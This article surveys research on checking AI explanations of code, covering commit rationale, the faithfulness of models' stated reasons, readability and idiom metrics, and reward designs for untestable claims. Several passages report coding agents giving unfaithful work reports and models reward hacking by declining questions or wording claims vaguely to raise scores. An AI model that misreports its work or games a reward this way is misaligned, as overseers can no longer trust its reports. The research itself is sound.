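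Projects differ greatly in how much rationale they record. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2024) covers the part of Linux that forces a program to stop when memory runs out. Of 366 commit messages, 98.9% had at least one sentence containing rationale, and on average about 61% of a message's sentences did.

The contrast with the Java projects is probably partly real, because the Linux project asks developers to explain why they are making a change. But the researchers chose this component because they expected good explanations, and they counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale. When the three annotators could not agree on a sentence, it received every label any of them had chosen. Agreement on rationale was 0.603 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, even though the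 researchers calculated it after meetings to resolve differences.

*CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) reports shares between 84.9% and 94.3% for four other Linux modules. It uses a classifier trained on the earlier labels, so these figures depend on the same generous definition.

A checker can also miss reasons that developers recorded. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025), in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, tried to detect rationale from grammar, by looking for phrases that express a cause, purpose or manner. Their best version found 317 of the 774 sentences that annotators had labelled as containing both a decision and its rationale. It missed a sentence that proposed removing a call "which will make the code easier to read". A pipeline that relied on such a method would often wrongly report that no reason had been recorded.

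### "Not supported" and "false"

Of the 63 Java commits, 29 had no documented need. A checker that treated every undocumented reason as false would reject any explanation of why those 29 changes were necessary, including the correct one.

If the author's reason had no effect on how likely they were to write it down, a missing record is no evidence for or against C5b. It counts against C5b only if this author or project usually records reasons like avoiding contention.

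Finding a different reason is more informative. If the author wrote that a team rule required `ConcurrentHashMap`, C5b becomes much less likely, although the author might also have wanted to avoid contention.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions built into coding agents, records whether the evidence includes a reason for the change in question, a reason only for a wider change that came with it, or no reason. This scheme could help with C5b, so the table adapts it.

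| What the records contain | Verdict on C5b |
|---|---|
| A note by the author, from the time of the change, about threads waiting for a lock | Supported |
| A reason for adding the cache, but none for the choice of map | Not supported |
| No reason at all | Not supported |
| A note by the author giving a different reason | Contradicted, unless the author had both reasons |

A verdict of "not supported" applies only to the records searched, so the checker should list them. Sun and colleagues, for instance, left out chat logs and mailing lists because these were not consistently available. Some of the missing reasons may be in those sources.

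### When the author is a model

If a user asks a coding agent for a price cache and the agent writes `PriceCache`, "the author" in C5 and C6 could mean either the user or the agent. The agent probably chose the map, but the user may have decided about expiry. If neither thought about expiry, C6b is false.

A session log, which records the conversation and the agent's actions, can settle some of these questions. An instruction such as "prices never change while the server is running, so keep them forever" would be excellent evidence for C6b. For the agent's own choices, the log may contain several kinds of evidence:

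- **Events that preceded a change.** *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that links each changed snippet of code to the benchmark failure that led to the change. This shows why the agent changed something, though not why it chose one fix over another.
- **Reasoning produced before the code.** *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose reasoning claimed that the existing code handled every email field, when it handled only the first two. The agent then submitted an incorrect patch. The false belief fits the error, so it may well have caused it.
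- **The agent's report afterwards.** *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyses 339 unfaithful claims in such reports, including faulty technical explanations. It warns that accepting a report without checking the underlying records rewards the report rather than the work.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tries to recover intent from session logs. A language model reads the session log and the code change, then writes a specification that includes a section called "Intent and Rationale". A second agent implements the specification without seeing the log or the original change. The system then scores the result out of 6: up to 3 points for tests taken from the session, up to 2 for other required behaviours, and 1 if a model judges that the new code matches the original intent.

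The study used 72 real coding sessions from one company. The average score was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the second agent worked from the developer's own summary of the change. Revising the weaker specifications up to three times raised the average to 5.74. Part of that gain comes from the scoring method, because the researchers kept the best score for each task, so the average could not fall.

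This is good evidence that the specifications describe what the code should do, but much weaker evidence that they give the right reasons. As with Eghbali and colleagues' reconstruction method, the second agent could write the same code from a specification that gives a false reason. The prompt also defines "Intent and Rationale" as what the code changes achieve, which is closer to the goal than to the need.

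One of their examples shows that the score depends little on the reason. A developer had rewritten a clean-up tool, and the summary explained that the old version wasted its limited database writes on records that didn't exist. Code built from this summary scored only 0.5, mainly because the summary left out exact rules and a build setting. The generated specification included those details and scored 6.

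In *Abductive Vibe Coding*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) instead assume that the agent's explanation is untrustworthy. The agent has to produce a tree of hypotheses that, if true, would show that the code is adequate. Software checks the logical steps and whichever hypotheses it can, and the user receives the remaining hypotheses as a checklist. The proposal is at an early stage, and the paper does not include an evaluation.

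One example is a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. Software can verify that a higher risk score never leads to a milder decision. One of the hypotheses left for the user is that the program's risk categories are "informed by" accepted guidelines. This could mean that the categories agree with the guidelines, which an expert could check, or that the guidelines influenced the agent, which is a historical claim like C5b. The method needs only the first meaning, because its purpose is to justify the code, not to explain how the agent arrived at it.

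### Whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour

Suppose the agent's log includes the sentence "I'm using `ConcurrentHashMap` to avoid lock contention." The log records the agent's stated reason, but the choice may have had another cause, such as how often `ConcurrentHashMap` appears in similar training examples. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output.

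*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' explanations of their own answers help predict what those models will do in altered versions of the same situation. Other models made the predictions, with and without the explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that gave them. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

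Stated reasons help predict a model's behaviour, but about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained even for the best models. In one unfaithful case, a model had to decide whether a car should swerve. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, contrary to its earlier explanation. Moral dilemmas are very different from choosing a Java class, so the figures may not apply to code.

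A similar test could provide evidence about C5b, because a pipeline can rerun a model under changed conditions but not a human author. The pipeline could give the agent the original request many times, then the same request with a note that only one thread will ever use the cache. With one thread, there is no contention to avoid. The figures below are invented.

| Runs that chose `ConcurrentHashMap` with the original request | Runs that chose it with the one-thread note | Effect on C5b |
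|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Counts against it |
| 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Counts in its favour |

The second result would not prove C5b, because the note also removes every other reason for a concurrent map, such as preventing lost entries. A better comparison might keep several threads but state that they will rarely use the cache at the same time, so that contention is rare but thread safety still matters.

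The test needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers to the same request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests neglect this variation, and notes that even removing a comma can change a model's output. A pipeline should also try several wordings of the note and include harmless changes for comparison.

Such a test measures how the model tends to choose, which may differ from what happened in the original session. It also requires the same version of the model and the full context it had when it wrote the class. If the user made the decision about expiry, rerunning the agent would provide no evidence about C6b.

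## Claims that code is readable or idiomatic

C7, the claim that `PriceCache` is readable, could mean that programmers like its style or that they can work out what it does. Programmers can rate code highly for readability and still misunderstand it. The class is short and has sensible names, so most Java programmers would probably rate it well. But some of them would also wrongly believe C2, that `get` returns null when `load` finds nothing, when in fact `get` throws an exception.

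People also call code readable because it follows a style guide or uses a familiar idiom. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim about `PriceCache` | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers rate it as readable | Ask them for ratings | Whether they understand it |
| Programmers understand it quickly and correctly | Time them and ask questions about its behaviour | Whether they could also change it safely |
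| It follows a named style guide | Run a linter, a program that checks source code against a list of rules | Whether the rules help readers |
| It uses a particular idiom | Search the code for the pattern | Whether the idiom suits this class |

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between readability, which is how easily a reader can parse the code visually, and understandability, which is how well a developer can grasp its purpose and behaviour. A tidy function full of matrix algebra may be easy to parse but hard to understand for someone who doesn't know the mathematics.

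### Choosing the readers

Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* that readability depends on the reader as well as the program. They give the example of a four-line fragment of parser code that some programmers rated 5 out of 5 and others 1 out of 5. They suggest that some raters valued its brevity, while others disliked the missing indentation and cryptic names such as `xsp`.

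C7 becomes a definite claim once it names a group of readers and a threshold. If r is the rating from 1 to 5 that a randomly chosen member of the group gives the class, one version of C7 is

P(r ≥ 4) ≥ 0.8.

The group might be professional Java developers who have never seen the class. A survey can test this version of the claim. If 24 of 30 such developers give the class a 4 or a 5, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. This result would support the claim that most of these developers find the class readable, but it would not settle whether at least 80% do. It would also provide little evidence about beginners. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that novices may want more explicit comments, while experienced developers may care more about concise names and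 simple logic.

Programmers with similar professional backgrounds may agree more about whether code is readable. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports good agreement among such developers. According to Vitale and colleagues, that study had ten Java developers and an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) found no consistent agreement, even when programmers also assessed specific aspects of the code. The studies also differed in other ways, so the raters' backgrounds may not fully explain the different results.

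Average ratings are much steadier than individual ones. R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalyses ratings of short Java snippets by computer science students. Pairs of students agreed very little, but the rankings agreed well once the analysis combined them by year group. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how this can happen. If the correlation between two readers' ratings is r, the reliability of the average of n readers is

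nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, the average of nine readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.69, and the average of 120 readers' ratings has 0.97. A dataset can therefore give a precise estimate of average opinion but still predict an individual reader's opinion poorly. Vitale and colleagues found that even the best possible single label for each snippet (readable, neutral or unreadable) would match only 64% of individual judgments in one dataset and 47% in another.

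They also tried to predict each developer's own judgments by giving GPT-4o, a 2024 model, three of that developer's earlier ratings as examples. It did worse than an older model that ignored individual preferences, perhaps partly because people are inconsistent. The researchers sampled 384 pairs of ratings from each of two datasets, with each pair coming from one person. In 32% of the pairs from one dataset and 23% from the other, they could find nothing in the code to explain the ratings. Deciding whether the code explains the ratings is itself a matter of judgment, and the two researchers who checked the pairs initially disagreed on 6% and 15% of them.

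### Measuring readability from the text

Surveys are too slow for a pipeline that has to check thousands of explanations, so researchers have tried to predict ratings from the code. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), Buse and Weimer collected ratings of 100 Java snippets from 120 people, mostly computer science students. They trained a classifier to predict whether a snippet's average rating was high or low from simple features, such as line length, identifier length, indentation, and the number of parentheses and comments. The classifier was about 80% effective, better than the average human annotator.

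None of these features depends on what the words mean. For example, `map.get(id)` and `fog.hat(ox)` have the same line length, identifier lengths and punctuation. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features*, argue that a readability model should also treat code as text. The features they add include how readable the comments are and how much vocabulary different parts of a method share.

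A metric that predicts readability ratings doesn't necessarily predict comprehension. In later work, Scalabrino and colleagues examined 121 metrics describing code, its documentation and the developers reading it. According to the summary by Simões and Venson (2025) in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, individual metrics correlated only weakly with comprehensibility, and combinations of metrics weren't accurate enough for practical use. A high readability score is therefore weak evidence that readers will understand `PriceCache` correctly.

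The older models may not work well on newer code either. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human Centered Approach* tested several of them on 120 AI-generated snippets that 390 programmers had rated. None of the models' scores correlated significantly with the ratings.

Metrics can also conflict with what coding agents claim about their own work. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.4 million commits by coding agents for messages containing words such as "readability" and "clarity". They then measured the code before and after 403 of the matching commits, all of which changed Python files. The Maintainability Index, which combines code size with measures of complexity, fell in 56.1% of them. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%.

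These results show that an agent's claim to have improved readability is poor evidence that these metrics improved, but they don't show that the agents' claims were false. The median change in the Maintainability Index was only −0.12, on a scale that runs to 100, and some commits included unrelated changes that could have affected the metrics. Most importantly, the study had no human readers judge the code, and a change can make code longer but easier to follow.

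A single readability score can also hide important differences. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human solutions to 2,735 Python tasks with those from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The overall scores were similar, but the models' code had its own typical problems, such as unnecessary complexity and redundant comments. An explanation that points out a redundant comment is easier to check than one that calls the code "fairly readable".

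### BTTF and the six datasets

Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, built a readability model called BTTF that combines simple features of the text with measurements from language models. The language models don't give opinions. Instead, BTTF uses them to measure how predictable the code is. If a language model assigns probability p to the next piece of text given everything before it, the surprisal of that piece is

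s = −log₂ p.

A piece with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Renaming `id` to `zebra` in `PriceCache` would raise the surprisal at that point, because nothing earlier in the code makes that name likely.

BTTF has 11 features:

- **Four describe the surface of the code**, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line.
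- **Two use embeddings**, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. One of these features measures how widely the meanings of the identifiers are spread.
- **Five use surprisal**, for example at the start of each identifier or in the least predictable fixed values.

The model adds up these features with fixed weights. All 11 weights are negative, so more operators per line or more surprising names always lower the score. The weights remained negative when Wang and Barr tried 15 combinations of language model and embedding model. A low score is easier to explain than a language model's rating because each feature's contribution is visible.

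Wang and Barr tested BTTF on 1,100 samples from six datasets with human ratings. They trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. For comparison, they asked GPT-6.1 Sol to rate every sample three times and averaged its ratings. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column is for a 2011 model by Posnett and colleagues that uses only the number of lines, the variety of symbols, and a measure of program size called Halstead volume.

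| Dataset | Samples | BTTF | GPT-6.1 Sol | Three-measure model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.500 |
| Buse | 100 | 0.674 | 0.206 | 0.751 |
| Scalabrino | 200 | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.519 |
| Dorn | 360 | 0.552 | 0.521 | 0.470 |
| Schnappinger | 304 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.606 |
| JetBrains | 119 | 0.540 | 0.604 | 0.324 |
| Average | | 0.638 | 0.537 | 0.528 |

BTTF has the best average and is the most consistent of the three. Its lead of 0.101 over GPT-6.1 Sol has a 95% confidence interval from 0.038 to 0.165. But the average gives every dataset equal weight, so MBJP, which has only 17 programs with two ratings each, counts as much as Dorn. Wang and Barr also labelled MBJP themselves while developing the model. Without MBJP, BTTF still leads with an average of 0.592, but by only 0.058 over the three-measure model at 0.534, and GPT-6.1 Sol averages 0.493.

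The 0.638 figure may also overstate performance on new data. Wang and Barr used all six datasets to choose the 11 features, so each held-out dataset had already influenced the design. GPT-6.1 Sol did not have this advantage, but the three-measure model had a similar one on the Buse dataset because its designers developed it using that dataset.

Students provided most of the ratings in the Buse dataset and all of those in the Scalabrino dataset. A model that matches these ratings predicts how readable students find code, and professional developers may judge it differently.

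### Obvious damage and subtle differences

Language models are much better at noticing badly damaged code than at ranking ordinary code. Wang and Barr took 100 Java classes and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and made them worse in 13 ways, such as removing comments, scrambling names and inserting unrelated code. A model was correct if it scored the damaged version lower than the original. GPT-6.1 Sol was correct for 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases, compared with 93.8% and 87.6% for BTTF.

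Scalabrino and colleagues' model scored only 61.4% on the Java classes, and 23.7% when the damage was to names. The lower score for names may be partly because shorter names produce shorter lines, which that kind of model tends to rate as more readable.

The researchers assumed that every change made the code less readable, and no human readers checked the damaged versions. That assumption is safe for scrambled names but less safe for removed comments, since some comments are redundant. The test also checks only whether the score drops, so a tiny drop for a ruined class still counts as correct.

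Rating readability is a different task when the code has no obvious damage, as in a snippet that Wang and Barr call Buse/66. Its three Java statements select a row in a table, find the program listed there and create a pop-up menu for it. The names are mostly sensible, but the first statement passes the unexplained values `row, 0, false, false`, and the last line is 116 characters long. The average rating from 121 people was 2.6 out of 5, which put the snippet near the 15th percentile of its dataset. BTTF predicted about the 13th percentile. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20, near the 85th percentile of its own ratings for that dataset.

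GPT-6.1 Sol gave the snippet a high score even though its answer mentioned several of the problems: the unexplained values, the short variable name `p` and the long final call. A list of specific problems can therefore be useful even when the accompanying score is not. Wang and Barr chose this snippet to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. The correlation of 0.206 for the whole Buse dataset is better evidence that they are common there.

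That low correlation may mean that GPT-6.1 Sol is poor at judging short fragments, some of which lack closing brackets, or that it applies different standards from the students who rated them. The three-measure model, which doesn't use the meaning of names, reached 0.751 on the same dataset, so the students' ratings seem to depend heavily on how much text a snippet contains and how dense it is. GPT-6.1 Sol came much closer to the human ratings in the Schnappinger and JetBrains datasets.

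A judge of C7 would face the harder task, because `PriceCache` is ordinary code with no obvious damage and no worse version for comparison.

Earlier models agreed less closely with human raters. For the CoReEval benchmark, Ouédraogo and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate the readability of 656 snippets. The models rated 65.0% of them as readable, while human raters rated 43.7% as readable. The gap was widest for CUDA, a platform for programming graphics processors, where the figures were 49.4% and 16.2%. The correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java and close to zero for Python and CUDA. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.521 on the Dorn dataset, which includes all three languages, suggests that newer models have improved considerably.

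A reward based on a judge as lenient as those older models would often credit explanations that call mediocre code readable, so explanations that call all code readable would score well. Subtracting a constant from every score would reduce the leniency but would not correct the ranking.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. When Ouédraogo and colleagues gave the models six explicit criteria, such as nesting depth and reading flow, the average error barely changed, from 0.983 to 0.996 points on a five-point scale, although it fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for Java test code. The models also disagreed with one another more, perhaps because they weighed the criteria differently. People have similar difficulties. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) notes that human assessments of readability and style are often hard to reproduce because the guidelines are ambiguous.

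A model can also give the same code different ratings. Simões and Venson asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score 12 Java classes ten times each. They repeated this after removing comments, obscuring names or fixing problems that a linter had reported. The scores varied between repetitions in about 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the version of the code. Averaging several answers would reduce this variation. But most of the scores didn't vary at all, and a model that gave 18 out of 20 to Buse/66 every time would still disagree with the readers.

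### Linters and pattern detectors

A linter can check code against a style guide without a human reader. It usually parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and searches the tree for patterns that break a rule. It gives the same result for the same code as long as its version and settings don't change.

A linter's rules may have little to do with readability in a particular case. A rule against one-letter names would flag `p` in `PriceCache`, even though `p` appears only within a few lines and its type, `Price`, makes its meaning clear. Simões and Venson explain that static analysis tools can measure the proportion of comments in a class and the length of its names, and can check whether the names are in a dictionary. The tools do not assess whether the comments help or whether the names suit the program, so a linter that relies on these checks would probably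 not flag a change from `PriceCache` to `WeatherReport`.

Idioms often have a recognisable shape too. In Python, for example, programmers normally write the second of these loops:

```python
for i in range(len(prices)):
    print(prices[i])

for price in prices:
    print(price)
```

A pattern detector can find the first loop by searching for `range(len(...))` where the code uses the index only to read from the same list. Pylint, a Python linter, has a rule for such loops. The detector has to check how the code uses the index because a loop that also prints each item's position still needs the index, and the Python idiom for that case is `enumerate`.

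For C8, the claim that `PriceCache` is idiomatic Java, a detector could look for code that reads a key from a map, checks for null, and then puts a new value under the same key. `get` does this. Java has had a single method for this task, `computeIfAbsent`, since 2014, and many experienced programmers would expect to see it. It is also the fix for the double load described earlier.

The match is evidence against C8, but not conclusive evidence, because the idiom also changes what the class does. The table compares the current code with `computeIfAbsent` and with an older idiom based on `putIfAbsent`, which stores a value only if the key has none and returns any existing value.

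| Form | Available since | Loads when two calls for a missing price overlap | Do both callers get the same price? | Result when `load` finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get`, then `put` (current code) | Java 5 | Up to two | Not always | Exception |
| `get`, then `putIfAbsent` | Java 5 | Up to two | Yes, if the code returns the price already stored | Exception |
| `computeIfAbsent` | Java 8 | One | Yes | Null |

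Adopting the idiom only to make the code look more familiar therefore also changes its behaviour, and not every change is an improvement. According to Java's documentation, the calculation inside `computeIfAbsent` should be short, because other threads may have to wait while `load` runs, and it must not update other entries in the same map. A database query that takes several milliseconds is long by this standard, and `load` could not store related prices while running.

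An experienced programmer could therefore reasonably prefer `putIfAbsent` and accept an occasional extra query, or use a caching library that handles loading and expiry. Experts may agree on what each version does but still disagree about which is idiomatic when `load` is slow.

### Idioms that change with the version or project

Before Java 8 introduced `computeIfAbsent`, the `putIfAbsent` form was the natural choice for a shared cache. In Java 8, `computeIfAbsent` could take a lock even when the map already held the key. Java 9 made this less common, but some code written for Java 8 calls `get` first to avoid the lock. An automatic detector might classify that call as redundant.

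Similar changes happen in other languages. Python programmers first inserted values into text with the `%` operator, then with the `format` method, and since 2016 with f-strings, which put the values directly in the text. Code that used `%` throughout was normal in 2005, but many reviewers would ask for f-strings today. A project that supports very old versions of Python may have good reason to avoid them.

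Projects also set their own conventions. If the rest of a project uses a caching library, the project's maintainers might find a hand-written `PriceCache` surprising in any form. A checker could search the project for similar code and count how often each form appears. If 40 caches use the library and none use `computeIfAbsent`, that is good evidence of what the project's programmers expect, even if most other Java programmers would expect something else.

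Counting can also mislead, because common code isn't always what experienced programmers recommend. Old patterns stay in codebases long after better ones become available, and language models are trained on that code. The `get`-then-`put` pattern is so common that it would probably have low surprisal under a language model. A surprisal-based measure could therefore rate the current `PriceCache` as highly idiomatic, even though `computeIfAbsent` would fix one of its faults.

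In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) use surprisal in this way to score decompiled C code, which a program reconstructs from a compiled file, usually with meaningless names such as `iVar1`. They treat low average surprisal as a sign of familiar, idiomatic code. For instance, `i++` is more familiar in a loop than `iVar1 = iVar1 + 1`. They remove all comments first, because comments raise the average and would make well-documented code score worse.

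Another part of their score, Idiomatic Quality, checks for signs of decompiled code, including unclear names, `goto` statements and hexadecimal numbers. They penalise bad patterns instead of rewarding good ones because a coding agent could easily add good patterns just to raise its score. This works well for their purpose, since decompiled code has many recognisable faults. It would be less useful for C8, because `PriceCache` could avoid every such pattern and still not be what experienced Java programmers expect.

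Votes are another possible source of evidence. Ye and colleagues took the most upvoted human solution to each problem on LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, partly because they considered votes a sign of idiomatic style. Votes reflect the opinions of real programmers, but people may also vote for a solution because it is fast, clever or well explained. The voters are solving short exercises, so what they like may not suit a class that a team has to maintain for years.

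## Leaving untestable claims out of the reward

Exclusion means giving untestable claims no weight in the reward, neither credit nor penalty. The reward is still the share of claims whose tests pass, but only testable claims count. If k of t testable claims pass, it is

R = k / t,

however many untestable claims the explanation also makes.

The case for leaving out untestable claims is that every pass or failure then comes from running a program, which anyone can run again to check the result. A language model that graded C5, the claim about why the author chose `ConcurrentHashMap`, would often have to guess. If it tended to accept any reason that mentioned performance, the model in training could learn to mention performance. Leaving C5 out avoids these grading errors because no model has to decide whether the claim is true, though a model still has to sort the claims into testable and untestable,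 and it will make mistakes.

### How vague wording raises the score

Under exclusion, the explanation of `PriceCache` scores 1/2, because C1 passes and C2 fails. Suppose the model replaces C2, "returns null when `load` finds nothing", with "handles missing prices gracefully". No test can determine what counts as graceful, so the pipeline drops the claim and the score rises to 1/1. The explanation no longer contains the false statement, but it doesn't specify what happens when a price is missing, and the word "gracefully" obscures the exception that the code throws.

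If the model corrected C2 instead, the score would be 2/2, which is no better. For a model that isn't sure what the code does, the vague version is the safer choice.

Other ways of scoring untestable claims create different incentives.

| Credit for an untestable claim | C1–C8 as written | With the vague version of C2 | With C3–C8 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the ratio | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
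| None, as if it were false | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Half | 1/2 | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| Full, as if it were true | 7/8 | 1 | 1/2 |

If untestable claims count as false, the model gains nothing by wording claims vaguely, but it can quadruple its score by deleting all six untestable claims. It would learn to say nothing about thread safety, design or intent, even when a commit message gives the author's reason.

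Half credit may look like a fair compromise. With u untestable claims, the score is

R = (k + u/2) / (t + u),

so each untestable claim pulls the score towards 1/2. An explanation with one correct testable claim out of four scores 0.25. Adding six untestable claims raises this to 0.40, and adding 96 raises it to 0.49. If three of the four were correct, six untestable claims would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.60. Padding therefore helps any explanation whose testable accuracy is below one half, and those are the explanations that most need correcting.

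*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in KnowRL, a method for training models to answer factual questions. Its reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. In four training runs that departed from KnowRL's published set-up, the model declined 97% to 100% of questions. In a run that followed the set-up more closely, it declined only about 0.2%, so the incentive doesn't always lead to widespread refusal.

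### Rewording and drift

The incentive to be vague under exclusion doesn't depend on the numbers in the `PriceCache` example. Suppose a model has written m testable claims and expects a of them to pass. It is considering another claim, which it thinks will pass with probability q. If it states the claim precisely, its expected score is (a + q)/(m + 1). If it words the claim too vaguely to test, or omits it, its expected score is a/m. Vagueness is better when

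q < a/m.

A precise claim therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to pass than the average of the other claims. If a model has nine claims that are certain to pass, adding a tenth with a 95% chance of passing would lower its expected score from 1 to 0.995, even though most readers would want the tenth claim.

Small differences like this can matter in training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when all the rewards are close.

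A score that excludes some responses can rise while the model gives fewer correct answers. When Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's published model on 500 questions, it declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but the reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the method's accuracy measure excludes declined questions.

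Claims that were untestable from the start, such as C5, raise a milder problem. When they are excluded from the reward, training does not directly push them to be more or less accurate. They may still drift, because GRPO gives each response one overall score and adjusts the probability of all its words accordingly. An invented reason therefore becomes more likely if it appears in an explanation whose tests all pass, and less likely if it appears in a poor one. These effects should largely cancel unless invented reasons tend to accompany accurate testable claims.

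Drift may leave C5 about as accurate as it was before training, whereas rewording consistently replaces testable claims with vague ones. A trainer could look for rewording by counting the testable claims in each explanation, and for drift by having people check a sample of the untestable ones.

### Measuring accuracy in factual prose

Researchers who measure the accuracy of long factual answers must also choose which claims to count. FActScore, designed for biographies, splits a text into short claims and treats them all as checkable. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that this unfairly penalises text that mixes facts with other material. SAFE, a later method with the same assumption, extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim to check.

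VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. A language model then compares each claim with Google search results. VeriScore extracted an average of 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's responses to creative-writing prompts, compared with 2.08 for biographies. Human raters preferred its list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

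VeriScore excludes claims only during extraction. In a sample of 320 extracted claims, human annotators found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so they lower the score equally. In `PriceCache`, it would probably ignore C7 as an opinion but keep C5, because C5 describes an event. If no search result mentioned the author's reason, C5 would count against the explanation.

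To discourage very short answers, VeriScore combines precision with recall. If an answer makes T verifiable claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S/T, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where K is the median number of claims in the answers that the researchers collected for that type of task. With K = 20, an answer containing one true claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.095.

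VeriScore takes about 60 model calls and searches and 100 seconds to check a typical answer. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, partly so that developers could use it in training. It was 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80.

VeriFastScore also changes the recall formula to min(T/K, 1), which counts false claims as well as true ones. This would be a weakness in a reward. With K = 20, an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.67, and adding ten false claims leaves the score unchanged. Under VeriScore's formula, the false claims would lower the score to 0.50.

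Amatya and colleagues tested how reliable such measures are. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims extracted by VeriScore. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalise many true claims. VeriScore also gave credit for true claims that didn't answer the question, and removing these lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for methods that gave long answers. Changing K could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

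They also compared five training methods meant to improve factual accuracy, all on the same 8-billion-parameter model. None clearly improved on the untrained model. The only significant gains were a small one in F1@K on biographies and a misleading one in precision, from a method that had learned to give one-word answers. The researchers ran each method only once, and some for much less time than in the original studies, so the comparison doesn't show that the original gains were false.

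### Loss of detail in training

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a training reward of 1 if the evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for poor formatting and lack of detail. The judge's instructions exempted opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers from this check.

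An all-or-nothing reward further encourages a model to make fewer claims, because ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right have about a 60% chance of all being right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test questions | Training | Claims per answer | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer |
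|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | None | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| FActScore | Reward on the answer | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| FActScore | Reward on the answer and a summary of its reasoning | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact | None | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact | Reward on the answer | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact | Reward on the answer and a summary of its reasoning | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

Every trained version made fewer claims. On LongFact, where most claims were already correct, they gave 6 to 10 fewer correct claims per answer. On FActScore, the version whose training also rewarded the reasoning gave more correct claims than before, so a shorter answer isn't always less informative. Some of the reduction on FActScore came from the trained models declining about 30% of the questions.

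Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. They then tried rewarding the number of claims. The answers became longer, but on all three sets of questions they were less accurate than with either of the other two rewards compared.

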